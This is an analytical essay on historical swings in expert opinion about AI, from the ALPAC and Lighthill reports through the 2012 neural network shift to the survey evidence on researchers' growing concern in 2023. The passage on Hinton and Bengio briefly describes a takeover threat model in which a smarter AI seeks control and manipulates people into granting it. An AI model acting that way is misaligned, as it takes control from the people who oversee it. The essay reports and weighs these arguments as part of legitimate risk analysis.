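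The findings on machine translation in ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) were damning. After eight years of work, the Georgetown project still needed people to edit its output, and the edited version took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary translation. Readers of unedited machine translations in physics read 21 percent more slowly and understood 29 percent less than readers of human translations. The Air Force's edited machine translations cost $36 per thousand Russian words, compared with $33 for contract translators. There was also no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

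Victor Yngve ran the machine translation project at MIT, which had received more than $900,000 from the NSF. He was therefore speaking against his own interest when he agreed with the committee that machine translation served no useful purpose without editing.

ALPAC counted $19.8 million of government support up to 1965, although Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks only $12–13 million of it paid for American research on machine translation. The committee's yearly figures show that the sponsors did not all raise or cut funding at the same time. Air Force spending fell from $1.5 million in 1959 to about $0.6 million in 1962, rose to $2 million in 1964 and dropped to $0.7 million a year later. The CIA's support for Georgetown ended in 1963, while the NSF's grants rose from about $0.65 million in 1961 to $1.5 million in 1964.

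Hutchins points out that projects at three other universities had ended by 1964, while two more continued into the 1970s. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, already described the committee and its report as steps in a decline. Still, substantial US government funding stopped for about twenty years after 1966, and Hutchins recalls that people came to keep quiet about their interest in machine translation.

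ALPAC had not asked for that. Its chairman wanted the NSF to spend $2.5–3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, more than the government had spent on machine translation in an average year. The committee had considered only the needs of American officials and scientists, who mostly wanted Russian translated into English. Hutchins agrees that the committee's scepticism was right at the time, but faults it for ignoring commerce and other languages. Research continued in Europe and Japan.

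### What *Perceptrons* proved

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort simple images by adjusting the strength of connections between artificial neurons. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what machines with one layer of adjustable connections cannot do, or can do only if they are impractically large.

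The shortest example of such a limit is a unit that should respond when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, w₁ and w₂, and responds if the total exceeds a threshold t. For it to respond to either input alone, w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. For it not to respond when both are off, t must be at least zero. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds t, so the unit responds when both inputs are on, and no choice of weights can prevent this. Adding a unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem if the added unit detects when both inputs are on and suppresses the response.

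Specialists knew this long before 1969. A review by J. K. Hawkins used the same example in 1961, and Rosenblatt's own 1962 book listed fifteen unsolved problems, including one that Minsky and Papert later analysed at length. But nobody had a reliable way to train a network with several adjustable layers.

Most of the people and money had also gone. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to adaptive filters and antennas, and the Stanford Research Institute ended its neural network project when funding ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt never got the large grant he wanted. The Office of Naval Research could offer only $40,000 or $50,000 at a time. ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, could spend millions, but it backed the rival approach of programming computers to manipulate symbols. A colleague recalled in 1971 that Rosenblatt had recently received hundreds of thousands of dollars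 a year but ended with very little. The colleague blamed the Mansfield amendment, a rule in the 1970 defence budget that required research to have direct military relevance.

So the book cannot have caused most of the withdrawal, though Minsky had been making some of its arguments since the late 1950s. Its readers mistakenly applied proofs about single-layer networks to all neural networks. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to several layers was sterile, and they said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important problem.

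Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the broader reading of the results to the rise of symbolic AI, whose supporters had gained control of resources and authority. He argues that researchers in the field could reasonably have interpreted the results in other ways. Copying explains only part of what happened. Many people who had never studied the proofs presumably accepted the verdict of those who had, but some of those who gave the verdict were promoting a competing programme. There were also good reasons to stop. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the Office of Naval Research, later said that a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the day. Interest returned in the 1980s, after researchers popularised backpropagation, a method for training several layers at once.

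### The Lighthill report

In Britain, one body, the Science Research Council, provided most of the money for university science. Its chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view of AI. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, this was meant to help the council decide on grant requests. In the *Lighthill Report* (1973), Lighthill called the result a "highly personal view" formed in two months of reading and correspondence. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found an estimate of his expenses for 39 days at £12.60 a day.

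Lighthill saw respectable, if disappointing, progress in advanced automation and in computer models of the nervous system. He was much harsher about the work meant to connect the two, which he called building robots. He blamed many of the field's failures on the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers ten options at each of twenty steps, for example, faces 10²⁰ possible sequences, and a computer a thousand times faster would let it look only three steps further.

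Lighthill's argument was serious, but little of his evidence was new. He relied on ALPAC for machine translation, so anyone who treated the two reports as independent verdicts counted one investigation twice. Agar shows that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's concerns about cost. Suppose a critical report had a 90 percent chance of appearing if AI was failing and a 60 percent chance if it was not. Its appearance would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which would raise a reader's confidence that AI was failing from 50 percent to 60 percent. Readers who could follow the arguments might reasonably have become more confident than that.

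A note in the archive that holds the report describes a massive, almost decade-long loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the council. The loss was mostly British. According to *From So Simple a Beginning*, American defence funding for AI had also fallen well below its 1960s level by the 1970s, but the demand for military relevance is a more likely cause than a report to a British council.

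Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, wrote in 1973 that he basically agreed with Lighthill. In October 1982 he and a colleague recommended a "significant upgrading" (quoted by Agar) of staff and facilities at Edinburgh, the centre that had suffered most from Lighthill's report. By then Japan had begun a large national computing programme, and the British government soon started its own, which included AI. Fear of falling behind Japan may have mattered as much as any discovery researchers had made since 1973.

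### Expert systems and Lisp machines

In the 1980s companies began buying expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules taken from specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one of the best known to check and complete customers' orders, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used.

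The market for these machines, worth roughly half a billion dollars a year, began to collapse in 1987 because general-purpose workstations could run the same software for less. Expert systems lost favour more slowly, as their owners found that the rules were expensive to update and that the programs could fail absurdly on cases nobody had foreseen. The Defense Department's research agency cut its AI spending in the same years.

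Each company learned about upkeep from its own system, so disappointment could have built up unseen and become public all at once, as in an informational avalanche. But every buyer could see the price of a workstation, which is enough to explain what happened to the machine makers. Companies seem more likely to have copied each other during the boom, when they could see competitors opening AI departments long before they could see whether those departments paid for themselves.

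### The swing to neural networks after 2012

The largest swing in the other direction followed the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs assigned photographs to 1,000 categories. An answer counted as an error if the right category was not among the program's five best guesses. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network with eight layers. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the next best team.

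| Year | Winning error rate | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | Features designed by hand |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Features designed by hand |
| 2012 | 15.3% | Neural network, 8 layers |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Neural networks |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Neural network, 22 layers |
| 2015 | 3.6% | Neural network, 152 layers |

With 100,000 test images, chance would typically change the gap between two teams by about 0.2 percentage points, and this gap was 10.9 points. Most computer vision researchers changed methods within a couple of years. They could train similar networks themselves, and different teams kept lowering the error rate.

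Speech recognition provides a partly independent check. Groups at Microsoft, Google and IBM had already found that neural networks made fewer errors on the groups' own recordings, though Hinton's students had helped bring them the method. The 2012 result was much weaker evidence about language or reasoning. Anyone who concluded then that neural networks would succeed at those too guessed correctly, but only later results justified that conclusion.

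### A few funders or a cascade?

The six tests give a different pattern for each episode.

| Test | Machine translation, 1966 | *Perceptrons*, 1969 | Lighthill, 1973 | Lisp machines, 1987 | Neural networks, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the swing followed | Poor results, some years before the report | Training problems and lost funding, mostly before the book | One commissioned report | Cheaper rival computers | A measured result |
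| Size | Fair for Russian texts, too large for the whole field | Too large for networks with several layers | Too large for the new evidence | About right | About right for images |
| Separate groups | Europe and Japan continued | Few groups, all with the same obstacle | US funding fell for other reasons | Buyers all saw the same prices | Speech researchers had already moved |
| Private views | Supporters later kept quiet | Supporters objected in print | Supporters objected in print | Buyers had little reason to pretend | Little reason to hide doubts |
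| Reasons | Tests of cost and comprehension | Proofs, stretched too far | Arguments, partly borrowed from ALPAC | Prices and upkeep | Error rates that others could reproduce |
| Lasting | About 20 years in the US | Until the 1980s | Almost 10 years | The machines never recovered | Still holds |

Most of the collapses have a simpler explanation than a cascade. A few officials saw that projects had not delivered what their supporters had promised, and they stopped funding them. The Science Research Council was a single body, and the three American agencies had commissioned ALPAC jointly. When such a funder withdraws, hundreds of researchers change subject within a few years. Those who leave because their grants have ended may still believe everything they believed before, even though their departure looks like a mass change of mind from outside. Their leaving therefore adds nothing to the evidence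 that persuaded the funder.

The spending figures also support this account. If the agencies had been copying each other, the NSF should have hesitated when the CIA stopped paying Georgetown, but it increased its grants instead. The agencies were in regular contact, so each probably knew what the others were doing.

The account explains what came afterwards less well. Funders' disappointment with Russian translations does not explain why people who had never seen one repeated for decades that machine translation had failed. The account also does not explain why students took a proof about one-layer networks as a reason to avoid networks with three layers. Copying explains how long these winters lasted better than it explains how they began, much as with the twenty-year decline in hormone therapy.

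### What Gartner's curve predicts

Many people expect every AI boom to end in a winter because they have seen the *hype cycle*, a curve that the consulting firm Gartner has published since 1995. Expectations rise from a "technology trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations", fall into a "trough of disillusionment", then climb a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Gartner's analysts use their judgement to place each technology on the curve and estimate how many years it will take to reach the plateau.

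Few technologies seem to complete the hype cycle. In 2016 the venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's annual charts of emerging technologies. Of the more than 200 technologies he counted, over 50 appeared for only a single year, and just a handful moved along the curve roughly as predicted. *The Economist* estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the full cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. In *Comparing technological hype cycles* (2013), van Lente, Spitters and Peine found that the peaks and disappointments of internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors differed a good deal in shape.

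Part of the hype cycle pattern comes from picking out the moment of greatest excitement, since there will be less excitement afterwards whatever the technology. Neural networks had peaks around 1960, around 1990 and after 2012, so a curve with a single peak doesn't fit their history. The curve may be a useful warning that early publicity runs ahead of early use, but it is little help in judging a swing in expert opinion, because it predicts disappointment whether or not the technology works.

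### Investment and capability in 2026

People discussing an AI bubble often confuse doubts about whether investors will get their money back with doubts about whether the technology works. In August 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, but that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time. The first remark is more informative because he had an obvious interest in making the second. That October the Bank of England warned that share prices of AI-focused companies looked stretched.

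Both of Altman's statements could be true. Suppose a company spends $50 billion on chips that last five years. To recover the money, it must earn $10 billion a year from them after running costs. If competitors with equally good systems force prices down until it earns only $6 billion a year, its investors lose $20 billion, even if the systems improve every month.

The second doubt is hard to sustain in late 2026. AI systems are still advancing fast in mathematics, programming and other fields, whereas ALPAC could point to machine translations that were worse than those demonstrated ten years earlier. A crash now would look more like the one in 1987, when computers that worked well lost their market to cheaper ones.

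A fall in share prices would therefore be weak evidence about capability. If a crash had a 50 percent chance of happening while progress continued and a 60 percent chance if progress stalled, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.2 in favour of a stall. A crash would be even weaker evidence about whether AI is dangerous. Tests of the systems themselves are much better evidence of what they can do. A crash could still slow later progress, because the companies that train the largest models would have less money for chips and staff. That slowdown should appear in test results some time after funding fell, whereas in the 1960s the poor results came before the funding cuts.

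## Measuring the 2023 rise in researchers' concern about AI

In 2023 many AI researchers began to say publicly that AI might cause a catastrophe. They may have become more worried, or just begun to voice worries they already had. They may also have come to expect powerful AI sooner. Anonymous surveys are a better guide to what researchers believed than open letters, which show what they were willing to say publicly. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran such a survey a few months before the subject became news.

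### The public statements

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute publishes a letter calling for a pause in AI training |
| 1 May 2023 | Hinton's departure from Google becomes public |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on extinction |

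The March letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It had more than a thousand signatures within about a week and eventually more than 30,000. But anyone could sign online, and the organisers removed some fake names, so the total is a poor measure of opinion among AI researchers. Bengio signed the letter, but Hinton did not.

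Hinton and Bengio both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It had about 350 signatories on the day it came out. The statement called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" and compared that risk to pandemics and nuclear war, but it gave no probability. A researcher could honestly sign it whether they put the risk at 5 percent or 50, and could have done so in 2016 too. The signatures therefore don't show that anyone had changed their mind. There is also no count of those who saw the statement and declined to sign. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, was the most prominent researcher missing from the list.

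### What researchers estimated in private

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions several times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with one from 2016. The 2022 survey closed on 3 August, almost four months before ChatGPT came out. The 2023 survey ran from 5 to 24 October, after every event in the table above.

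For each survey, the group invited people who had published at leading AI venues in the previous year. It drew on two conferences for the 2022 survey and on five conferences and a journal for the 2023 survey. Respondents had to assume that unaided machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the surveys called "high-level machine intelligence". They then divided 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Random subsets of respondents also answered more direct questions about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

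| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Extremely bad outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, average | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share who gave it at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from AI, median | not asked | 5% | 5% |
| Extinction or similar from AI, average | not asked | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| The same, from loss of control over AI, average | not asked | 20.5% | 19.4% |
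| Extremely good outcome, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share who want more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The constant median of 5 percent is the best-known result, but it can miss changes in opinion. People like round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5 percent until half of the respondents answer 10 or more, and then it jumps to 10. It was close to jumping in 2022, when 48 percent answered 10 or more. The direct questions in 2023 had different medians even though the responses were similar. The median was 10 percent for extinction from loss of control, where 51 percent of respondents answered 10 or more, and 5 percent for extinction from AI in general, where 47 percent did. Both medians were the same as in 2022.

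The averages are more sensitive, but they don't show a clear rise either. The average for extremely bad outcomes fell by five points. The average for extinction from AI rose by half a point, but only 149 people answered that question in 2022. Based on the spread of answers in an earlier version of the paper (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024), the true change was probably between a three-point fall and a four-point rise.

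A survey like this could easily miss a small group of researchers who changed their minds. If one researcher in fifty had moved from 1 percent to 50 percent, the average would have risen by only about one percentage point. Each survey also drew a new sample, so the results cannot show whether particular people changed their minds. The surveys are good evidence against a large shift across the field in those fourteen months, but a few hundred researchers could still have changed their minds.

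Researchers had grown more pessimistic before 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, the median chance they gave to an extremely good outcome halved, and the share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from about half to about two-thirds. That share rose only two more points in 2023, the year of the open letters. But the trend wasn't smooth. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of authors at the same two conferences in which the median chance given to extremely bad outcomes was 2 percent.

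Answers to two other questions suggest that most of the field did not share the pause letter's view. In autumn 2023, 35 percent of respondents said slower AI progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 percent preferred faster progress. AI Impacts had not asked this in 2022, so there is no earlier figure. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The share who thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research fell from 59 percent in 2022 to 55 percent in 2023.

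### Expected dates

Researchers' expectations about timing changed much more. In 2022 their combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of being feasible by 2060, but in 2023 the date was 2047. The date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022.

| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | – | 2029 | 2027 |
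| 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines could do every job | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

Forecasts for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a song that could pass for a famous singer's, moved by an average of only one year. They became earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys and later for the other 11. The average shift was small partly because researchers already expected most of these tasks within about ten years, which left little room for a thirteen-year shift.

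None of these dates is very reliable by itself. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, yet researchers put the two almost seventy years apart. Their answers also depended on the form of the question. Half of the respondents named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a given probability, and they put a 50% chance 17 years away. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put a 50% chance 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the shift from 2022 to 2023.

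The shift is still real, because Grace and colleagues used both forms of the question in both years and gave them equal weight. Even the slower 2023 figure of 34 years is shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a later reanalysis, recommends pooling the questions about tasks and jobs and showing how widely individual forecasts differ. That seems wise, because the forecasts differ by decades and a single headline year doesn't show this.

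Forecasts of high-level machine intelligence can move earlier while the estimated chance of catastrophe stays at 5 percent, because respondents answer the question about outcomes on the assumption that it arrives at some point, whether in 2047 or 2060. But the date greatly affects the danger within a given period. A straight line between the 10 and 50 percent dates puts the chance of arrival by 2040 at about 24 percent in the 2022 forecast and 36 percent in the 2023 one. Someone who expects a 5 percent chance of catastrophe soon after arrival would therefore have raised her estimate of a catastrophe by 2040 from 1.2 to 1.8 percent. She has reason to be half as worried again about the next two decades, even though her answer to the survey's question about outcomes would not change.

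### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

A separate survey from before ChatGPT also found considerable concern. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a May and June 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced ChatGPT's underlying methods. The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, about 5 percent of those who qualified.

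Of those who took a side, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. "Plausible" is a weak word, so someone who put the chance at 1 percent might have agreed. But some respondents objected that nuclear war was too extreme a comparison and said they would have accepted a milder one. The sample leaned towards Americans and Twitter users. Still, a third of respondents shared the concern six months before ChatGPT, so it was hardly a fringe view.

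Respondents also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree with each statement. Comparing these guesses with the actual answers can show whether a view is more common than people realise, as it would be if many researchers kept it to themselves. Respondents did not underestimate agreement on general questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with broad human-like abilities. Fifty-eight percent said AGI should be an important concern for their field, and respondents had correctly guessed that opinion was close to evenly split.

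Respondents were much worse at judging opinion on other subjects. Only 17 percent thought that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but on average they guessed that 47 percent did. Michael and colleagues suggest that popular discussion of large models had misled people about what researchers thought. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses made the largest errors on average. A researcher's impression that "everyone in the field" had become worried in 2023 is therefore weak evidence, especially if it came from social media.

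### Objections to the surveys

When the 2023 results came out in January 2024, headlines said researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Several researchers objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, had read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many were written from the perspective of people who fear extinction. He also complained that, for some questions, respondents had to assume machines will eventually outperform people at everything, which not every researcher accepts.

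That assumption cannot have produced the 5 percent, because the direct questions about extinction did not include it and their medians were 5 or 10 percent. Dietterich's doubt that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis is harder to answer, and the results support it. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction through loss of control cannot be more probable than extinction caused by AI in any way. Yet in 2023 the 661 respondents asked about loss of control gave an average of 19.4 percent, while the 1,321 asked about any cause gave 16.2 percent. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large in samples of this size.

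Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and regretted it, because the questions asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. But the loss-of-control question did name a broad mechanism, and respondents gave higher estimates for it, so more detail would not necessarily have made the answers less alarming.

A more worrying result about wording comes from a study that Grace and colleagues cite, in which college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk from AI almost a million times lower when they first saw the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a reply to critics that Katja Grace published in October 2025, points out that researchers have observed this effect only once. It adds that people who have thought more about the subject give similar or somewhat higher estimates, when their estimates should be lower if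 a little reflection made the risk seem tiny. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. But people who are already worried are more likely to study the subject, so neither finding shows that learning about it makes people worry.

Critics also questioned whether the respondents were representative. Only 15 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied. Without any assumption about those who didn't, the share of researchers who would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance could be anywhere from 6 to 91 percent. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, suspected that junior people and those keen to be heard were more likely to answer. She also noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others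 pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that has made extinction risk from AI one of its main causes.

AI Impacts has a good reply to most of this criticism. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the group paid respondents $50, which gave people with no strong views a reason to take part. About 95 percent of those who began the survey finished it. Among people who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of extinction risk was still 5 percent. Seniority made little difference to answers about extremely bad outcomes. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply than others but gave higher estimates, so their lower response rate probably reduced the overall estimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting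 and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that such surveys may include too many people who are optimistic about AI's potential, the opposite of what the critics feared.

The reply does not cover the missing ethics conferences, and some people did leave because of the questions. About 15 percent of those who looked at the questions answered none. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent, the median among everyone who opened the survey would be just under 5 percent. The survey therefore cannot show that the typical AI researcher puts the risk at exactly 5 percent, but losing people who disapproved of the questions would not turn a negligible median into a substantial one.

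Most of these objections matter less for measuring change, because a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out. Suppose researchers who give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance are always one and a half times as likely to reply as others. The true shares would then be 38 percent in 2022 and 29 percent in 2023, instead of 48 and 38, a fall of 9 points rather than 10. If the true share had instead risen from 48 to 60 percent, worried researchers would have had to become less than half as likely to reply as their colleagues to produce the 2023 result, in a year when the subject was in the news. The change from two venues to six probably does not explain the fall either, since researchers from the original two gave very similar answers to the full sample in 2023.

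### How far each measure moved

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, which could show whether private estimates rose after a delay. In its October 2025 reply to critics, AI Impacts said the results were "coming soon", but it does not appear to have published them since. The April 2026 review of AGI forecasting still used the 2023 figures.

On the evidence up to October 2023, the most visible change was in public statements. Several hundred prominent people signed a warning about extinction, but even if all of them had been publishing AI researchers, they would have been less than 2 percent of the roughly 21,800 authors whose names AI Impacts collected that year. Surveys detected no rise in private estimates of the danger, and on the broadest question the estimates fell. The expected arrival of high-level machine intelligence moved from about 37 years away to 24. An explanation of the 2023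 rise therefore has to account for a new willingness to speak publicly and much earlier expected arrival dates, but not for a field-wide jump in the estimated risk of extinction.

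## Explaining the 2023 rise

Four explanations could account for this mix of louder warnings, earlier dates and steady estimates of the danger. Researchers may have responded sensibly to what GPT-4 and its predecessors could do. They may have copied a few famous colleagues. They may have finally said what they had thought for years. Or a well-funded campaign may have made a minority's view look like the field's, as critics of the open letters argued. More than one may be true. Each has to fit the cases of Hinton and Bengio, who have both explained at length why they changed their minds.

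### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton gave three reasons for changing his mind in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023), an interview from the week after he left Google. A year or two earlier, a Google chatbot called PaLM had explained why his jokes were funny, his informal test of whether such systems understood anything. Systems like ChatGPT also seemed to know thousands of times more than any person, with about a trillion connections compared with the brain's 100 trillion or so. Early in 2023, he also decided that computers had a better way of learning than people. Thousands of copies of one model can each train on different data and pool the results by copying their connection strengths, at trillions of bits a second. People talking to each other share hundreds of bits a second by his estimate, and 39 by Bengio's.

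That last conclusion came partly from a failed project. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* reports that Hinton had been trying to build AI that used less energy by working more like a brain, and that it got worse as it became more brain-like. Few other people could have had this evidence. The advantage of copying connection strengths, by contrast, had existed for decades, but Hinton said in a later interview on The Singju Post that the networks of twenty or thirty years ago were so primitive that worrying about them seemed silly.

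None of these reasons is someone else's opinion. Hinton was already concerned when Roger Grosse, a colleague at Toronto, urged him to speak up.

Bengio recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an August 2023 essay, that he read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about losing control of AI. He followed its logic but thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then showed visible progress at deliberate reasoning, which he had thought such systems lacked. He had spent over two years on his own method for closing that gap, while GPT-4's designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing and data. By August he was 90 percent confident that human-level AI would arrive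 in 5 to 20 years.

Bengio cites Hinton for an argument he made in a talk at Cambridge in May 2023, where he explained why machines that matched the principles of human intelligence would automatically surpass it. Bengio had signed the March letter before Hinton resigned, so the resignation cannot have changed his mind, though the two are old friends and may have talked earlier. Bengio also gives some weight to what other people think. The first point in his summary of the case for worry, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), is that many experts believe superhuman abilities could arrive within a few years.

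People can misjudge why they changed their minds, and Bengio says that biases probably still affect his thinking. But both men were casting doubt on their life's work, and Bengio wrote that he would really like to be convinced he need not worry. Neither had an obvious motive to overestimate the evidence.

### How soon and how dangerous

Most of this evidence concerns how soon AI will surpass people. According to Fortune (2023), Hinton told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than humans. Brown sets out the separate argument for why that would be dangerous in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Hinton expects a system that can choose its own subgoals to discover that more control helps with almost any goal. If it is much smarter than people, it can manipulate them into giving it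 that control.

This argument depends little on GPT-4. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would eventually take control. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, told Will Heaven of MIT Technology Review in June 2023 that there was no more evidence of existential risk from AI than there had been in 1950. Low (2023) reposted Heaven's article as *The Reason Extinction Risk Has Become AI's Biggest Meme*. Whittaker's claim is too strong, because evidence that powerful AI is near is also evidence that any danger from it is near. But the chatbots of early 2023 provided little evidence about whether a far more capable system would seek power.

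Bengio had slightly more evidence. Programmers had cheaply turned chatbots into agents that pursued goals on the internet, and he realised that a little retraining could make a harmless model malicious. He also read more AI safety research and concluded, as the researchers who wrote it already had, that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

An earlier date was by itself a reason for Bengio, like the surveyed researchers, to be more concerned. Suppose that "decades to centuries" had meant a 10 percent chance of human-level AI within 20 years, and that he had always put the chance of a catastrophe soon after its arrival at 10 percent. If arrival before his new range is as likely as arrival after it, his 2023 forecast gives a 95 percent chance of arrival within 20 years. His estimate of the chance of a catastrophe in that time would then rise from 1 percent to 9.5 percent.

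On these assumptions, Bengio's odds of arrival within 20 years rose by a factor of 171. The surveyed researchers' odds of arrival by 2040 rose by a factor of only 1.8, although they had seen the same chatbots. Bengio's own research may explain some of the difference. The other researchers may also have reacted too little, as people tend to do with strong evidence, and AI's progress since then has favoured the shorter forecasts. Whatever the reason, Bengio moved too much further than his colleagues to have been following them.

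Before ChatGPT, the surveyed researchers' forecasts had moved later rather than earlier. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which recontacted earlier respondents in 2019, reports that the date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076.

Researchers' expectations about what would happen after that date hardly changed. Grace and colleagues report that in 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Respondents in 2023 also estimated how likely it was that some AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait that the median respondent considered less likely than not. In their review of the assumptions behind fears of AI catastrophe, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil place power-seeking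 systems at the centre of those fears. The trait researchers doubted most is therefore the key step in Hinton's argument.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI lab, changed his view on one question but not the other. In 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In June 2023 he told Heaven that the pace of development had led scientists to rethink the risks, but that he still struggled to see how AI could cause extinction.

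### What an open letter can show

The number of signatures on a letter depends on how many people the organisers reached and what share of them agreed. Readers who see 350 names can't tell from the list whether the organisers approached 500 people and most agreed, or approached 10,000 and hardly any did.

The organisers of the extinction statement could have found their signatories without anyone changing their mind. In the 2022 survey, 48 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. If that share held for the roughly 21,800 authors that AI Impacts later listed, about 10,000 researchers took the danger seriously before ChatGPT. Even if all of the first 350 signatories came from this group, the organisers would have needed only about one in thirty of its members.

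A missing signature is weak evidence of a researcher's views. Kyunghyun Cho of New York University, who once worked under Bengio, told VentureBeat that he generally never signs petitions. He also thought it would be ridiculous to write a letter declaring that a rogue AI was impossible. People who consider a risk small seldom organise to say so, so the absence of an equally famous counter-statement is not much evidence of agreement. Readers also cannot see who declined to sign, just as participants in the investment experiment could not see refusals, so they should not count each silent researcher as a vote against.

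Even people who signed the pause letter may not have agreed with all of it. For *Why They're Worried*, a student project at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 people in April and May 2023, mostly early signatories of the letter, and asked why they had signed. Of the 37 who replied, almost none had much hope of a pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Many had signed to get the attention of regulators or the public, and one thought the letter would make it easier for companies to justify being cautious. These 37 volunteers cannot represent the thousands who signed, but their answers are a reason not to count each signature as a prediction of catastrophe.

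The extinction statement makes only one claim, so it is harder to sign for reasons other than agreeing with it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Heaven that the group had avoided the phrase "existential risk" because it can mean different things to different people.

### How far imitation can explain the rise

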